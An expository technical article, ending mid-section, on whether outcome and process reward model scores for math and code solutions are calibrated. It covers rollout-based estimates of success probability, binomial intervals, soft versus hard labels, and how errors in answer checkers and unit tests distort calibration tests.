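# Measuring the calibration of outcome and process reward models on math and code

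## What a reward-model score is taken to predict

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number to another model's output. In mathematics and programming, the output is usually a worked solution from a large language model, and the number is usually between 0 and 1. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several candidate solutions, to steer a search through unfinished ones, and to reward a language model during reinforcement learning. Many people also read the score as the probability that the solution is right, which is accurate only if the scores are calibrated. If they are, about 80% of the responses that score 0.8 should be correct (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026, *Calibrated Decision Rewards*). To test this, evaluators must decide whether "correct" refers to a single step, a finished solution, or a result that does not exist yet.

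The two main kinds of reward model for reasoning are outcome reward models (ORMs), which score a finished solution, and process reward models (PRMs), which score a solution after each reasoning step. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes both training methods in one notation. For an ORM, each solution has one label y, equal to 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and the binary cross-entropy loss pulls the score towards the probability that y = 1. For a PRM, each step has its own label, and the same loss applies at every step up to the first wrong one. Developers leave out the later steps on the common assumption that everything after an error is wrong too.

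### One problem and its prefixes

Take the problem "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?" A language model might write:

1. There are 33 multiples of 3.
2. There are 20 multiples of 5.
3. Six numbers are multiples of both.
4. The total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

A checker is the program that decides success. Here it compares the final answer with 47; for a programming task it might run unit tests. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish such programmatic checks from learned evaluators, which are only proxies for them. Reward models are learned evaluators.

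A prefix is the problem together with the first steps of a solution. If the solution above is cut after step 2, the prefix contains two correct counts. One continuation subtracts 6 for the numbers that both counts include and reaches 47. Another omits this subtraction and reaches 53. The completion policy is the language model that writes the continuation, together with its sampling settings and length limit. A rollout is one sampled and checked continuation. The length limit matters because Hariri and colleagues count reaching it as an ending like any other, so a rollout that breaks off before a readable answer has an invalid answer.

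The success probability of a prefix h under a completion policy π is

p(h, π) = Pr(the checker accepts the result | π continues from h).

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way for a given question, partial solution and language model. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as the probability of a correct final answer given the problem and the steps so far. This leaves π out of the notation, although every rollout comes from some policy and the probability depends on which one. If a small model subtracts in six continuations out of ten and a large one in 99 out of 100, the same two lines of text have a success probability of 0.6 under the small model and 0.99 under the large one. Researchers can't observe p directly, so they sample N rollouts and estimate it as K/N, the share that succeed. The precision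 of this estimate depends on N.

A PRM normally receives the problem and the steps so far, but not which model will finish the solution. Park and colleagues give this as a reason to expect miscalibration. If one model has a 0.6 chance of finishing correctly from a given prefix and another has a 0.99 chance, a single score for that prefix cannot match both.

### Three readings of a score

The sample solution can contain wrong steps and still reach the correct answer. If step 1 wrongly gives 34 multiples of 3 and step 3 wrongly gives seven multiples of both, the errors cancel. The total is 34 + 20 − 7 = 47, and the checker accepts it.

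| The score as a prediction that... | Kind of target | Value for the flawed solution |
|---|---|---|
| this step is valid | 0 or 1 | 0 at step 1 |
| this finished solution is correct | 0 or 1, by the checker's verdict | 1 |
| this prefix will be completed correctly | a probability, for a given completion policy | after step 1, depends on how often the policy recovers |

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, checked solutions with correct answers by hand and found flawed steps in a substantial share of them, more often on harder questions. They reserve the name PRM for models that judge whether the current step is correct, and call a model that predicts the eventual result a value model. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that the literature often uses the two terms interchangeably.

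Step validity and success probability also change differently over the course of a solution. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) attach the validity label to the whole prefix, so once a prefix contains an error, every extension of it does too. Their main treatment sets self-correction aside. Success probability, p, can rise again after an error, for example if a policy that writes "34 multiples of 3" recounts two lines later. It can also fall after a valid step, if that step leads into a long calculation that the policy often gets wrong.

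The interpretation of step scores also affects how they should be combined. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) defines the PRM score of a whole solution as the probability that every step is correct, and computes it as the product of the step scores. This is valid if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are. It is not valid if each score is the probability that the solution will eventually succeed. If those probabilities are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 after three successive steps, the current estimate of success is 0.95, but the product is 0.68 because it counts the same uncertainty three times. Zhang and colleagues tried choosing among candidate solutions by the last score and by the product. The last score worked better for PRMs trained on rollout results, and the product worked better for PRMs trained on step judgements from people or a language model.

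### Where chance comes in

The four-step solution that ends in 47 is correct, and running the checker again gives the same verdict. Each step is likewise either valid or invalid. A score of 0.8 for a finished solution can therefore be read as a probability only across many solutions, by counting how many of those with that score pass. But the policy can continue a prefix in many ways, so a single prefix has its own probability of success, p. Park and colleagues make the same distinction between partial outputs, whose success is still uncertain, and finished ones, which a checker can settle. An ideal ORM would output only zeros and ones, while ideal scores for prefixes could fall anywhere in between.

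One definition of calibration covers both cases. Let S be the score and let Y be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is calibrated if

E[Y | S = s] = s

for every score s that occurs. For finished solutions Y is the checker's verdict. For prefixes Y is the result of one rollout, whose expected value is p, so the condition becomes E[p | S = s] = s. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses the same construction for robots, conditioning the success of a task on the prediction made partway through it.

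Calibration constrains only averages. If two prefixes with success probabilities of 0.6 and 1.0 both score 0.8, the scores are calibrated on the pair but wrong for each prefix. A model that gives every item the overall success rate is also calibrated, but its scores are useless for telling items apart. A score can also be calibrated over a pooled set of problems but miscalibrated on each problem.

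Outcome labels can produce scores for prefixes as well as for finished solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* takes the ORM's prediction only at the last token, but the same network yields a number at earlier tokens. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), the ORM has a training target after every step, namely whether the full solution ended in the right answer, and its score there estimates the probability of eventually getting that answer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) derives this from the squared-error loss. Suppose m training solutions start with the same prefix and k of them end correctly. The model must give the shared prefix a single score v, at a cost of

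k(1 − v)² + (m − k)v²,

which is smallest at v = k/m. That is the observed success rate of whichever policy wrote the training solutions. In practice a long prefix rarely occurs twice, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and the derivation promises nothing about a different policy.

### Testing a step-validity model as a probability of success

Researchers train many PRMs on the first kind of label in the table and then test them against the third. Park and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM that Zhang and colleagues built at Alibaba. They sampled solutions from six language models, cut each solution at every step, ran eight rollouts from each prefix with the model that wrote it, and compared the PRM's scores with the rollouts' success rates. The scores were mostly too high. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the average gap between score and success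 rate (the expected calibration error) was 0.098 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.279 for the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B. The PRM was the same for both, but each language model also wrote its own prefixes, so the difference can't be attributed to the completion policy alone. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026), which shares an author with the Park paper, also describes PRMs as often overestimating success.

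This PRM, however, was not trained to predict success. Zhang and colleagues labelled a step positive if at least one of eight rollouts from it reached the right answer, then kept only the solutions for which a language-model judge placed the first error at the same step as these labels did. Under the first rule alone, a prefix with success probability p gets a positive label with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is 0.90 when p is 0.25. A model that had learned this label perfectly would score such a prefix at 0.90 and look badly overconfident in a test against p. The filter adds to this effect because it discards a solution if all eight rollouts failed from a step the judge considered correct. Zhang and colleagues chose such labels deliberately. They argue that a correct step should get a 1 however hard the rest of the problem is, and after filtering, these binary labels gave better PRMs than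 success rates did.

The same PRM appears much better calibrated when its scores are compared with step validity. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested it on 16,548 human-labelled steps and found a calibration error of 0.012. This result is not directly comparable with those from Park and colleagues, because it was measured after an adjustment fitted on 100 labelled solutions, while theirs are for raw scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, whose own model was the PRM's competitor in the test.

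It still makes sense to test these scores against eventual success because of how people want to use them. Park and colleagues say people want to monitor a solution as it develops, abandon or backtrack from a poor one, and decide how much computation a problem deserves. Each use requires an estimate of the chance of eventual success, so a score that predicts success poorly is poorly suited to them, whatever labels the PRM was trained on. This argument seems right, provided the report states that the test measured prediction of eventual success. A large error is good reason not to treat the raw score as a success probability with that policy, but it is not evidence that the PRM misjudges steps. An estimate of success can also be mistaken for a judgment of correctness. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a PRM trained on rollout results estimates what the completing model can manage from a step,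 which may differ a good deal from whether the step is correct.

Rescaling the scores cannot fully correct the mismatch. Flawless prefixes from an easy problem and a hard problem should both get a validity score near 1, and no function of that score can map one to 0.95 and the other to 0.2. Park and colleagues found that standard rescaling methods often helped when a weak language model made the scores uniformly too high, but typically failed on problems from the AIME, a harder mathematics competition. They got lower errors by fine-tuning the PRM on rollout success rates.

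### Ranking candidates and setting a sampling budget

Whether calibration matters depends on how the score is used. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 select the same solution as their squares, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, so a badly miscalibrated model can rank perfectly. This holds when each solution gets a single score. If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, a distortion that preserves the order of the step scores can still change which solution wins. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.7 and 0.7 beats one with 0.9 and 0.5, by 0.49 to 0.45. If the distortion turns 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 into 0.6, 0.71 and 0.95, the first solution loses by 0.50 to 0.57.

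Setting a sampling budget needs the actual probability. Suppose each rollout from a prefix succeeds independently with probability p. All N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To have at least one success with probability C, this must be no larger than 1 − C, which gives

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p),

rounded up. At C = 0.99, a prefix with p = 0.5 needs 7 samples and one with p = 0.1 needs 44. If the score is 0.5 and the truth is 0.1, the formula still gives 7 samples, and the chance of a success among them is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, far short of 99%. An error in the opposite direction wastes 37 samples. The formula also takes for granted that something will recognise a correct solution once it is there.

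A calibrated score does not by itself guarantee the 99% success rate. If half the prefixes that score 0.5 have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.1, the score is calibrated, but at least one of 7 samples succeeds almost always in the first half and only 52% of the time in the second, or about 76% overall. Park and colleagues guard against this by setting budgets from a cautious estimate of p, which the true p should exceed in about 90% of cases.

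They tried the formula on MATH500 with C = 0.99 and a ceiling of 64 samples, scoring each question before the language model wrote anything. The raw PRM scores were so high that the formula allowed only about one sample per question, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8% of the problems, about the same as its single-sample rate of 22.6%. With the fine-tuned PRM, it used 64% of the full budget and solved 46.2%, against 47.6% with all 64 samples. Both runs used the original scores to choose among solutions, so the gain came entirely from the number of samples. Some of the gain may come from using a cautious, low-end estimate, which only the fine-tuned PRM supplied.

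## Estimating success probability from rollouts

To compare a PRM's scores with success probabilities, an evaluator must first estimate p, the probability of success, for each prefix. Park and colleagues do this by sampling in two rounds. First, a language model writes eight solutions to every question, and the researchers cut each solution after every step to get the prefixes. The same model then continues each prefix eight times at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how random the sampling is). The researchers estimate p as K/8, where K is the number of continuations that succeed.

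If six of eight continuations after step 2 of the counting problem reach 47, K/N is 0.75. By this estimate, a PRM score of 0.95 is 0.20 too high.

Most of the cost lies in the second round. Park and colleagues collected their calibration data on 500 questions from the MATH training set. If a solution has ten steps on average, which is an assumption, the number of completions is

500 questions × 8 solutions × 10 prefixes × 8 rollouts = 320,000,

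on top of the 4,000 original solutions. Completions from late prefixes are short. If each one writes only as many steps as the cut removed, the average is 4.5 steps, and the second round still produces 36 times as much text as the first. Six completing models need about 1.9 million completions between them, and 256 rollouts per prefix instead of eight would take 10.2 million for a single model.

The rollouts do not depend on the PRM, so evaluators can use one set to test any number of PRMs, but they need a new set for each new completion policy. Park and colleagues have published their rollouts. Evaluators can also reuse the eight original solutions as rollouts from the bare question.

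Some labels take less computation than rollouts but don't estimate the probability of success. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) labels a step by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer relative to wrong ones, which requires no rollouts. Labelling 10,000 solutions this way took 16% of the time and 2% of the generated tokens that labelling with eight rollouts did, and PRMs trained on these labels were better at finding the first wrong step. But the raw values can be negative or above 1, and the paper maps them to the range from 0 to 1 with a standard curve. A label of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of completions succeed, and a calibration test against p still needs rollouts.

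### How precise the estimate is

Suppose the rollouts from a prefix are independent and the policy's settings stay fixed. Each one succeeds with probability p, where success means the checker's verdict, mistakes included. K then follows a binomial distribution:

Pr(K = k) = C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N rollouts succeed. The mean of K/N is p, so the estimate is right on average. A single rollout, counted as 0 or 1, has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N independent rollouts has variance p(1 − p)/N. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between K/N and p.

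| Rollouts N | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.9 | 95% upper limit on p after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.177 | 0.106 | 0.369 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.206 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Halving the standard error requires four times as many rollouts, and reaching 0.05 at p = 0.5 requires 100. The difference between the estimates for two neighbouring prefixes is noisier than either estimate. If p is 0.5 before and after a step, the difference has a standard error of 0.25 with eight rollouts from each prefix. A fall from 6/8 to 4/8 is therefore weak evidence that the step lowered p.

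The last column of the table covers prefixes from which every rollout fails. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. This equals 2.5% when p = 1 − 0.025^(1/8) = 0.369, which is the upper end of the two-sided 95% exact interval. A score of 0.35 is therefore compatible with eight failures in eight rollouts, but not with 256 failures in 256.

Park and colleagues plot histograms of the PRM's score minus K/8 for each prefix, and some of these peak near 1. Rollout noise widens a histogram but can't shift its average, so the average overestimate does reflect the scores. A gap of 1 for a single prefix is less certain, because if the score is 1 and no rollout succeeds, p could be as high as 0.37 and the true gap as small as 0.63.

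### Intervals for a single prefix

The simplest 95% interval for p is K/N plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using K/N in place of p in the standard error formula. It fails when K is 0 or N, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point. Three other methods avoid this problem.

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, keeps every p under which a count at least as high as K, and a count at least as low, each have a probability of at least 2.5%. The Wilson interval keeps every p that satisfies

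|K/N − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/N),

so the standard error comes from the candidate p and not from the observed rate. The Beta-posterior interval starts from a prior distribution over p. With a flat prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the distribution after K successes is Beta(K + 1, N − K + 1), and the interval is its middle 95%.

| Successes out of 8 | Exact | Wilson | Beta posterior, flat prior |
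|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.369 | 0 to 0.324 | 0.003 to 0.336 |
| 4 | 0.157 to 0.843 | 0.215 to 0.785 | 0.212 to 0.788 |
| 6 | 0.349 to 0.968 | 0.409 to 0.929 | 0.400 to 0.925 |

The exact interval is the widest because it must contain the true p at least 95% of the time, whatever p is. Wilson intervals contain p close to 95% of the time on average over p, but can fall well short when p is near 0 or 1. If p = 0.02, for example, one success in eight rollouts puts the lower Wilson limit at 0.022, so the interval contains p only when all eight rollouts fail, which happens 85% of the time. The exact interval contains p 99% of the time in the same case.

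The accuracy of the Beta posterior depends on its prior. A flat prior has a mean of 0.5, but the success rates in a real set of prefixes may average much higher. An evaluator can fit the prior to the rates in the whole set, but should not build it from the scores of the PRM under test, because that would bias the estimates towards the scores they are meant to check. The choice of method hardly matters with many rollouts. After 256 failures in 256 rollouts, all three upper limits are between 0.014 and 0.015.

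### How many rollouts researchers use

Eight rollouts per step is a common choice. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, used eight to label about a million steps from 128,000 solutions, or about eight million completions in total. Lee, Hong and Lee used eight for their baseline. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, used VisualPRM400K-v1.1, a public set of solutions to problems with images. It has 16 rollouts for each of its 3.17 million steps, or about 51 million in total. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* uses the same data. One study of value networks used as many as 256 rollouts.

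Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of one prefix's success probability, but a calibration test averages over many prefixes. Across 1,000 prefixes with p near 0.5, rollout noise contributes a standard error of only 0.006 to the average success rate. The spread of the estimated rates is less reliable than their average because rollout noise widens it. If every prefix in a set had p = 0.5, about 7% of them would show at most one success or at least seven, and a reader could mistake them for unusually hard or easy prefixes.

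*Not All Thoughts are Generated Equal* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of rollouts, N, from 8 to 128. It measured how much each part of a long solution contributes, using a formula that combines K/N with the length of the text and subtracts a penalty of 0.25 when a part brings no gain in K/N over the part before. The resulting curves stabilized as N grew. The paper also proves that the error in this measure is at most ε/ln 2, where ε bounds the error in K/N, but the proof assumes that noise never changes whether the penalty applies. With eight rollouts and p = 0.5 both before and after a part, K/N rises by chance 40% of the time, which wrongly removes the penalty.

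Ning and colleagues cite Hoeffding's inequality for ε, a general bound on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true mean. At 95% confidence it gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2N), which is 0.48 for eight rollouts and 0.12 for 128. The bound for eight rollouts is too loose to be useful, and the binomial intervals above are narrower.

### Soft labels and hard labels

Researchers turn the count K into either a soft label or a hard label. A soft label is the rate K/N. A hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise, which is the rule Zhang and colleagues started from. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains a PRM on soft labels from about 200,000 solutions. *SCAN*, Xie and colleagues, and Li, Huang and colleagues use hard labels.

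The expected value of the soft label is p. For the hard label it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

which depends on N as well as on p. If only 5% of completions succeed, the hard label is positive 34% of the time with eight rollouts and 56% of the time with 16. With 256 rollouts, even a prefix that fails 99 times in 100 gets a positive label 92% of the time. Additional rollouts therefore make a soft label more precise, while they push the hard label towards 1 for every prefix that can succeed at all. *Athena* (2025) lists the number of samples, the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the completing model as the things a hard label depends on. It keeps only labels on which a weak and a strong completing model agree.

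With more than one rollout per prefix, a score can't be calibrated to both the soft label and the hard label unless every prefix is certain to succeed or certain to fail. If one rollout from a prefix succeeds with probability p, then at least one of N rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For N > 1, this is higher than p unless p is 0 or 1. If a score is calibrated to the soft label, prefixes with score s have an average p of s, so their average hard label is higher than s except in that case. Likewise, a score calibrated to the hard label is too high as a prediction of p.

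Converting between calibration against the success probability p and calibration against hard labels requires knowing how p varies among prefixes with the same score. Suppose prefixes that score 0.5 have an average p of 0.5, and a hard label is positive if at least one of eight rollouts succeeds. If every prefix has p = 0.5, then 99.6% get a positive label. If half of them always succeed and half always fail, only 50% get one.

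For VisualPRM400K, Li, Huang and colleagues report an average success rate of 0.857 per step. Only 3.6% of steps had no success in 16 rollouts, so the average hard label is 0.964. A PRM perfectly calibrated to these hard labels would overestimate success by 0.107 on average. Among the quarter of solutions with the lowest success rates, the average success rate is 0.601 and the average hard label is 0.874, a difference of 0.273.

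Li, Huang and colleagues also tested whether positive labels that rest on very few successes harm training. They trained on three quarters of the data: a random one, the one with the lowest success rates, and one that favoured solutions with both positive and negative steps. The last quarter produced the PRM that was best at detecting wrong steps, although it had about as many negative labels as the low-rate quarter (11.0% against 12.6%). They attribute the gap to unreliable positive labels. That is plausible, but the low-rate quarter still beat the random one, so the benefit of the extra negative labels seems to have outweighed the harm from the unreliable positives.

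Soft labels have critics too. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* objects that training on K/N treats a noisy estimate as if it were the true probability, and proposes to model the count K instead. For the predicted average the difference is smaller than it sounds. The usual cross-entropy loss for a score s is

−(K/N) log s − (1 − K/N) log(1 − s),

which is the negative log-likelihood of K successes under a binomial with probability s, divided by N and without a constant. In expectation it is smallest at s = p. A large model can still memorise the noise in individual labels, and a single score can't express how uncertain it is. The proposed model addresses the second problem by predicting a whole distribution over p.

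### What changes the success probability itself

Sampling more rollouts brings the observed success rate K/N closer to the success probability p of the policy that produced them. If people will use a different policy, K/N converges to the wrong value.

Temperature is one such setting. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, so in principle every rollout from a prefix is the same and p is 0 or 1. At higher temperatures p can lie in between. Suppose a correct continuation needs ten choices between two options, and at temperature 1 the model makes each choice correctly with probability 0.95. Its success rate is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%. At temperature 0.7 the odds of each correct choice rise from 19 to 19^(1/0.7) ≈ 67, and the success rate rises to 86%. If the model gives the wrong option a higher probability, lowering the temperature makes success rarer.

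A length limit lowers p by cutting off completions that would have succeeded. If 80 of 100 rollouts would reach the right answer with unlimited space, but 20 of those 80 run out of room, the success rate under the limit is 0.60. An evaluator who discards the 20 unfinished rollouts gets 60/80 = 0.75, which is too high for the rate under the limit and too low for the rate without it (0.80). The effect can also differ between prefixes of the same solution. Ning and colleagues took reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that produces long solutions, and had Qwen2.5-7B complete it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, including just the first part of that reasoning doubled the average response from roughly 2,500 to 5,000 tokens. A limit of 4,000 tokens could leave most answers to the bare question intact but cut off many that start from the first prefix. The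 PRM would then appear to become overconfident after one step only because the limit had lowered p.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Park and colleagues used one template for all six of their models. Lee, Hong and Lee report that language models' sensitivity to phrasing can bias estimates of a step's contribution, and they average over four versions of the same instruction. Their evidence comes from log-probabilities, so it doesn't show how much success rates change with phrasing. Averaging over prompts would also change the target in a calibration test from p under one prompt to the mean of p over four.

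The largest differences probably come from the completing model. The six models that Park and colleagues tested solve between 23% and 80% of MATH500 problems with a single sample. Each of those models continued its own reasoning, while Ning and colleagues had one model continue another's. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-7B did much better with about eight parts of the other model's reasoning than that model did on its own, so neither model's usual accuracy would have been a good estimate of p. To separate the effect of the text from that of the completing model, an evaluator would have to give the same prefixes to several models.

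Xie and colleagues see this dependence as a defect, since whether a step is correct should not depend on which model continues from it. They compared hard labels from seven completing models with human judgements of the same steps and found agreement on only 61% to 67% of them. Larger models did not agree more often, partly because a capable model can correct an earlier mistake, which gives the wrong step a positive label. Sampling more rollouts did not eliminate the disagreement either, because it reduces sampling error but an invalid step can still lead to success.

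To make the labels better reflect whether a step was valid, Xie and colleagues asked a language model to find rollouts that explicitly corrected the step, and counted those as failures. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 69%. This relabeling is unsuitable for testing predictions of success, because a rollout that repairs an earlier mistake and reaches the right answer is a success.

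## Checking finished solutions in math and code

A calibration test compares a reward model's scores with a checker's results, and checkers are sometimes wrong. If a checker often rejects correct answers such as "47." because of the full stop, a reward model that scores every solution correctly will look overconfident.

In math, a checker extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists string rules, numerical tolerances and symbolic algebra as ways to compare them. In programming, the checker runs the code against unit tests, each of which checks one piece of behaviour. The label is normally 1 only if the code passes every test.

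### Mistakes in checking math answers

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For one MATH500 problem, the reference answer is 448/15625, and an exact-match check rejected a model's answer of 0.028672, which is the same number. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives this example and counts checker errors over 500 answers. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

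The rates often quoted for these counts, 10.4%, 16.2% and 33.6%, are shares of all 500 answers. To work out the effect on calibration, an evaluator instead needs the share of correct answers that the checker rejects and the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If 300 of the 500 answers were correct, the 52 rejections would be 17% of the correct answers.

Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, can mislead in a similar way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model and found precision above 99%, but recall, the share of correct answers accepted, fell to 78% on a difficult dataset. A checker with 99% precision and 90% recall accepts 0.9% of wrong answers if half of all answers are correct, but 8.2% of them if nine in ten are correct.

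The reference answer may also be flawed. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected model answers marked wrong to use as deliberately bad labels. But 16.4% of them were correct and had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

A solution can reach the correct answer through wrong reasoning, such as getting 47 from 34 + 20 − 7 when the problem calls for a different calculation. This is a checker error only if the label is meant to show that the reasoning is correct, and better answer matching can't fix it.

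### An audit of four answer checkers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured the errors of answer checkers without asking anyone to judge answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers using 43 rules. Some rewrites, such as adding a full stop or a line break, can't change an answer's value, so any rejection is an error. Others, such as adding 1, do change the value, so any acceptance is an error. Running four checkers on the rewritten answers produced 307,420 verdicts.

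| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Inputs with a verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX notation | 79.9% | 100% | spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| String, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| DeepSeek-Math string normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | spaces and punctuation (50.3%) |

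The first two rows are settings of the same software library, so readers can't tell the error rate from a paper that names only the library. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of equivalent pairs, but that figure includes forms that the plain-expression setting is not meant to handle. The acceptance rates exclude such forms, so each row covers a slightly different set of answers.

The checker in the third row rejected no equivalent answers but crashed on 12.7% of them. An evaluator has to decide whether to count those crashes as failed solutions or exclude them from the test. The checker also accepted wrong answers, because its numeric comparison allows a relative error of 0.01%. For example, it accepts 47,001 when the reference is 47,000. In the audit, it accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller.

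Language models add stray full stops and line breaks less often than the audit did, so the 53.8% result does not mean the checker would reject 46% of correct answers in practice. The audit does show which answer formats to check by hand. Removing trailing punctuation before the comparison would probably eliminate many of the errors.

### Mistakes in unit tests

Weak tests accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that giving HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests lowered measured success rates by as much as 28.9%. But stricter tests can also reject correct programs. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that extended tests rejected, and inspection showed that only about half of those samples were wrong.

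Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems built from issues that developers had resolved in open-source Python projects. A language model reads the issue and changes the code, and hidden tests check that the change fixes the issue and breaks nothing else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

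In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour missing from the description. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

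OpenAI selected these problems because a model kept failing them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. If the tests for these 82 problems rejected every correct solution, and correct solutions were spread evenly over all 500 problems, only 84% of correct solutions would pass.

The effect of a faulty test also depends on the language model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter memorized from the project's release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the problem description did not. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass tests that reject other correct solutions, so an error rate measured on one model's solutions may not hold for another's.

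OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the full set), while engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews differed most on weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. This was the label engineers chose most often on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit may have missed some faults.

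### How checker errors distort a calibration test

The success probability p counts whatever the checker accepts. Let q be the probability that a result is really correct, a the share of wrong results that the checker accepts (the false-positive rate), and b the share of correct results that it rejects (the false-negative rate). Accepted results are either correct ones that the checker did not reject or wrong ones that it let through, so

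p = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a.

Suppose a reward model's score equals q exactly. The table gives the success rate that an evaluator would observe.

| Score = true rate q | a = 0.05, b = 0.10 | a = 0, b = 0.10 | a = 0.10, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.815 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

With both kinds of error, the perfect score looks overconfident above q = a/(a + b), which is 1/3 here, and underconfident below it. The observed and true rates agree only at that point. If the only errors are rejections of correct answers, as is nearly the case for rule-based math checkers, the score looks overconfident everywhere except at 0, and if they are wrong programs passing a weak test suite, it looks underconfident everywhere except at 1.

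An ideal outcome reward model (ORM) gives every correct solution a score of 1 and every incorrect one a score of 0. If the checker passes 5% of incorrect solutions (a = 0.05) and fails 10% of correct ones (b = 0.10), the pass rate is 90% for solutions scored 1 and 5% for those scored 0. When half the solutions are correct, the average gap between score and pass rate is 0.075, all of it due to the checker's errors.

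An ORM trained on a checker's verdicts can also learn the checker's errors. If it perfectly learns p, the probability that the checker accepts a solution, it gives a score of 0.815 to solutions that are correct 90% of the time, and a test with the same checker shows no calibration error. An ORM can therefore be calibrated to the checker's verdicts but not to correctness, and detecting the difference requires labels independent of the checker.

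If a and b are known, an evaluator can solve the formula for the true rate:

q = (p − a) / (1 − a − b).

An observed rate of 0.815 then gives (0.815 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.9. The correction assumes that a and b are the same at every score, which is doubtful. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that works without reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. Low scores tend to come from hard problems, so with such a checker a single average b would correct high scores too much and low scores too little. It is safer to estimate a and b separately for several score ranges, using human-labelled solutions.

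### When more rollouts help

Gupta and Joshi call a checker error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if the probability also depends on another feature of the response, such as its format. They also discuss systematic errors tied to particular problems, such as wrong reference answers. The type of error determines what additional rollouts can achieve.

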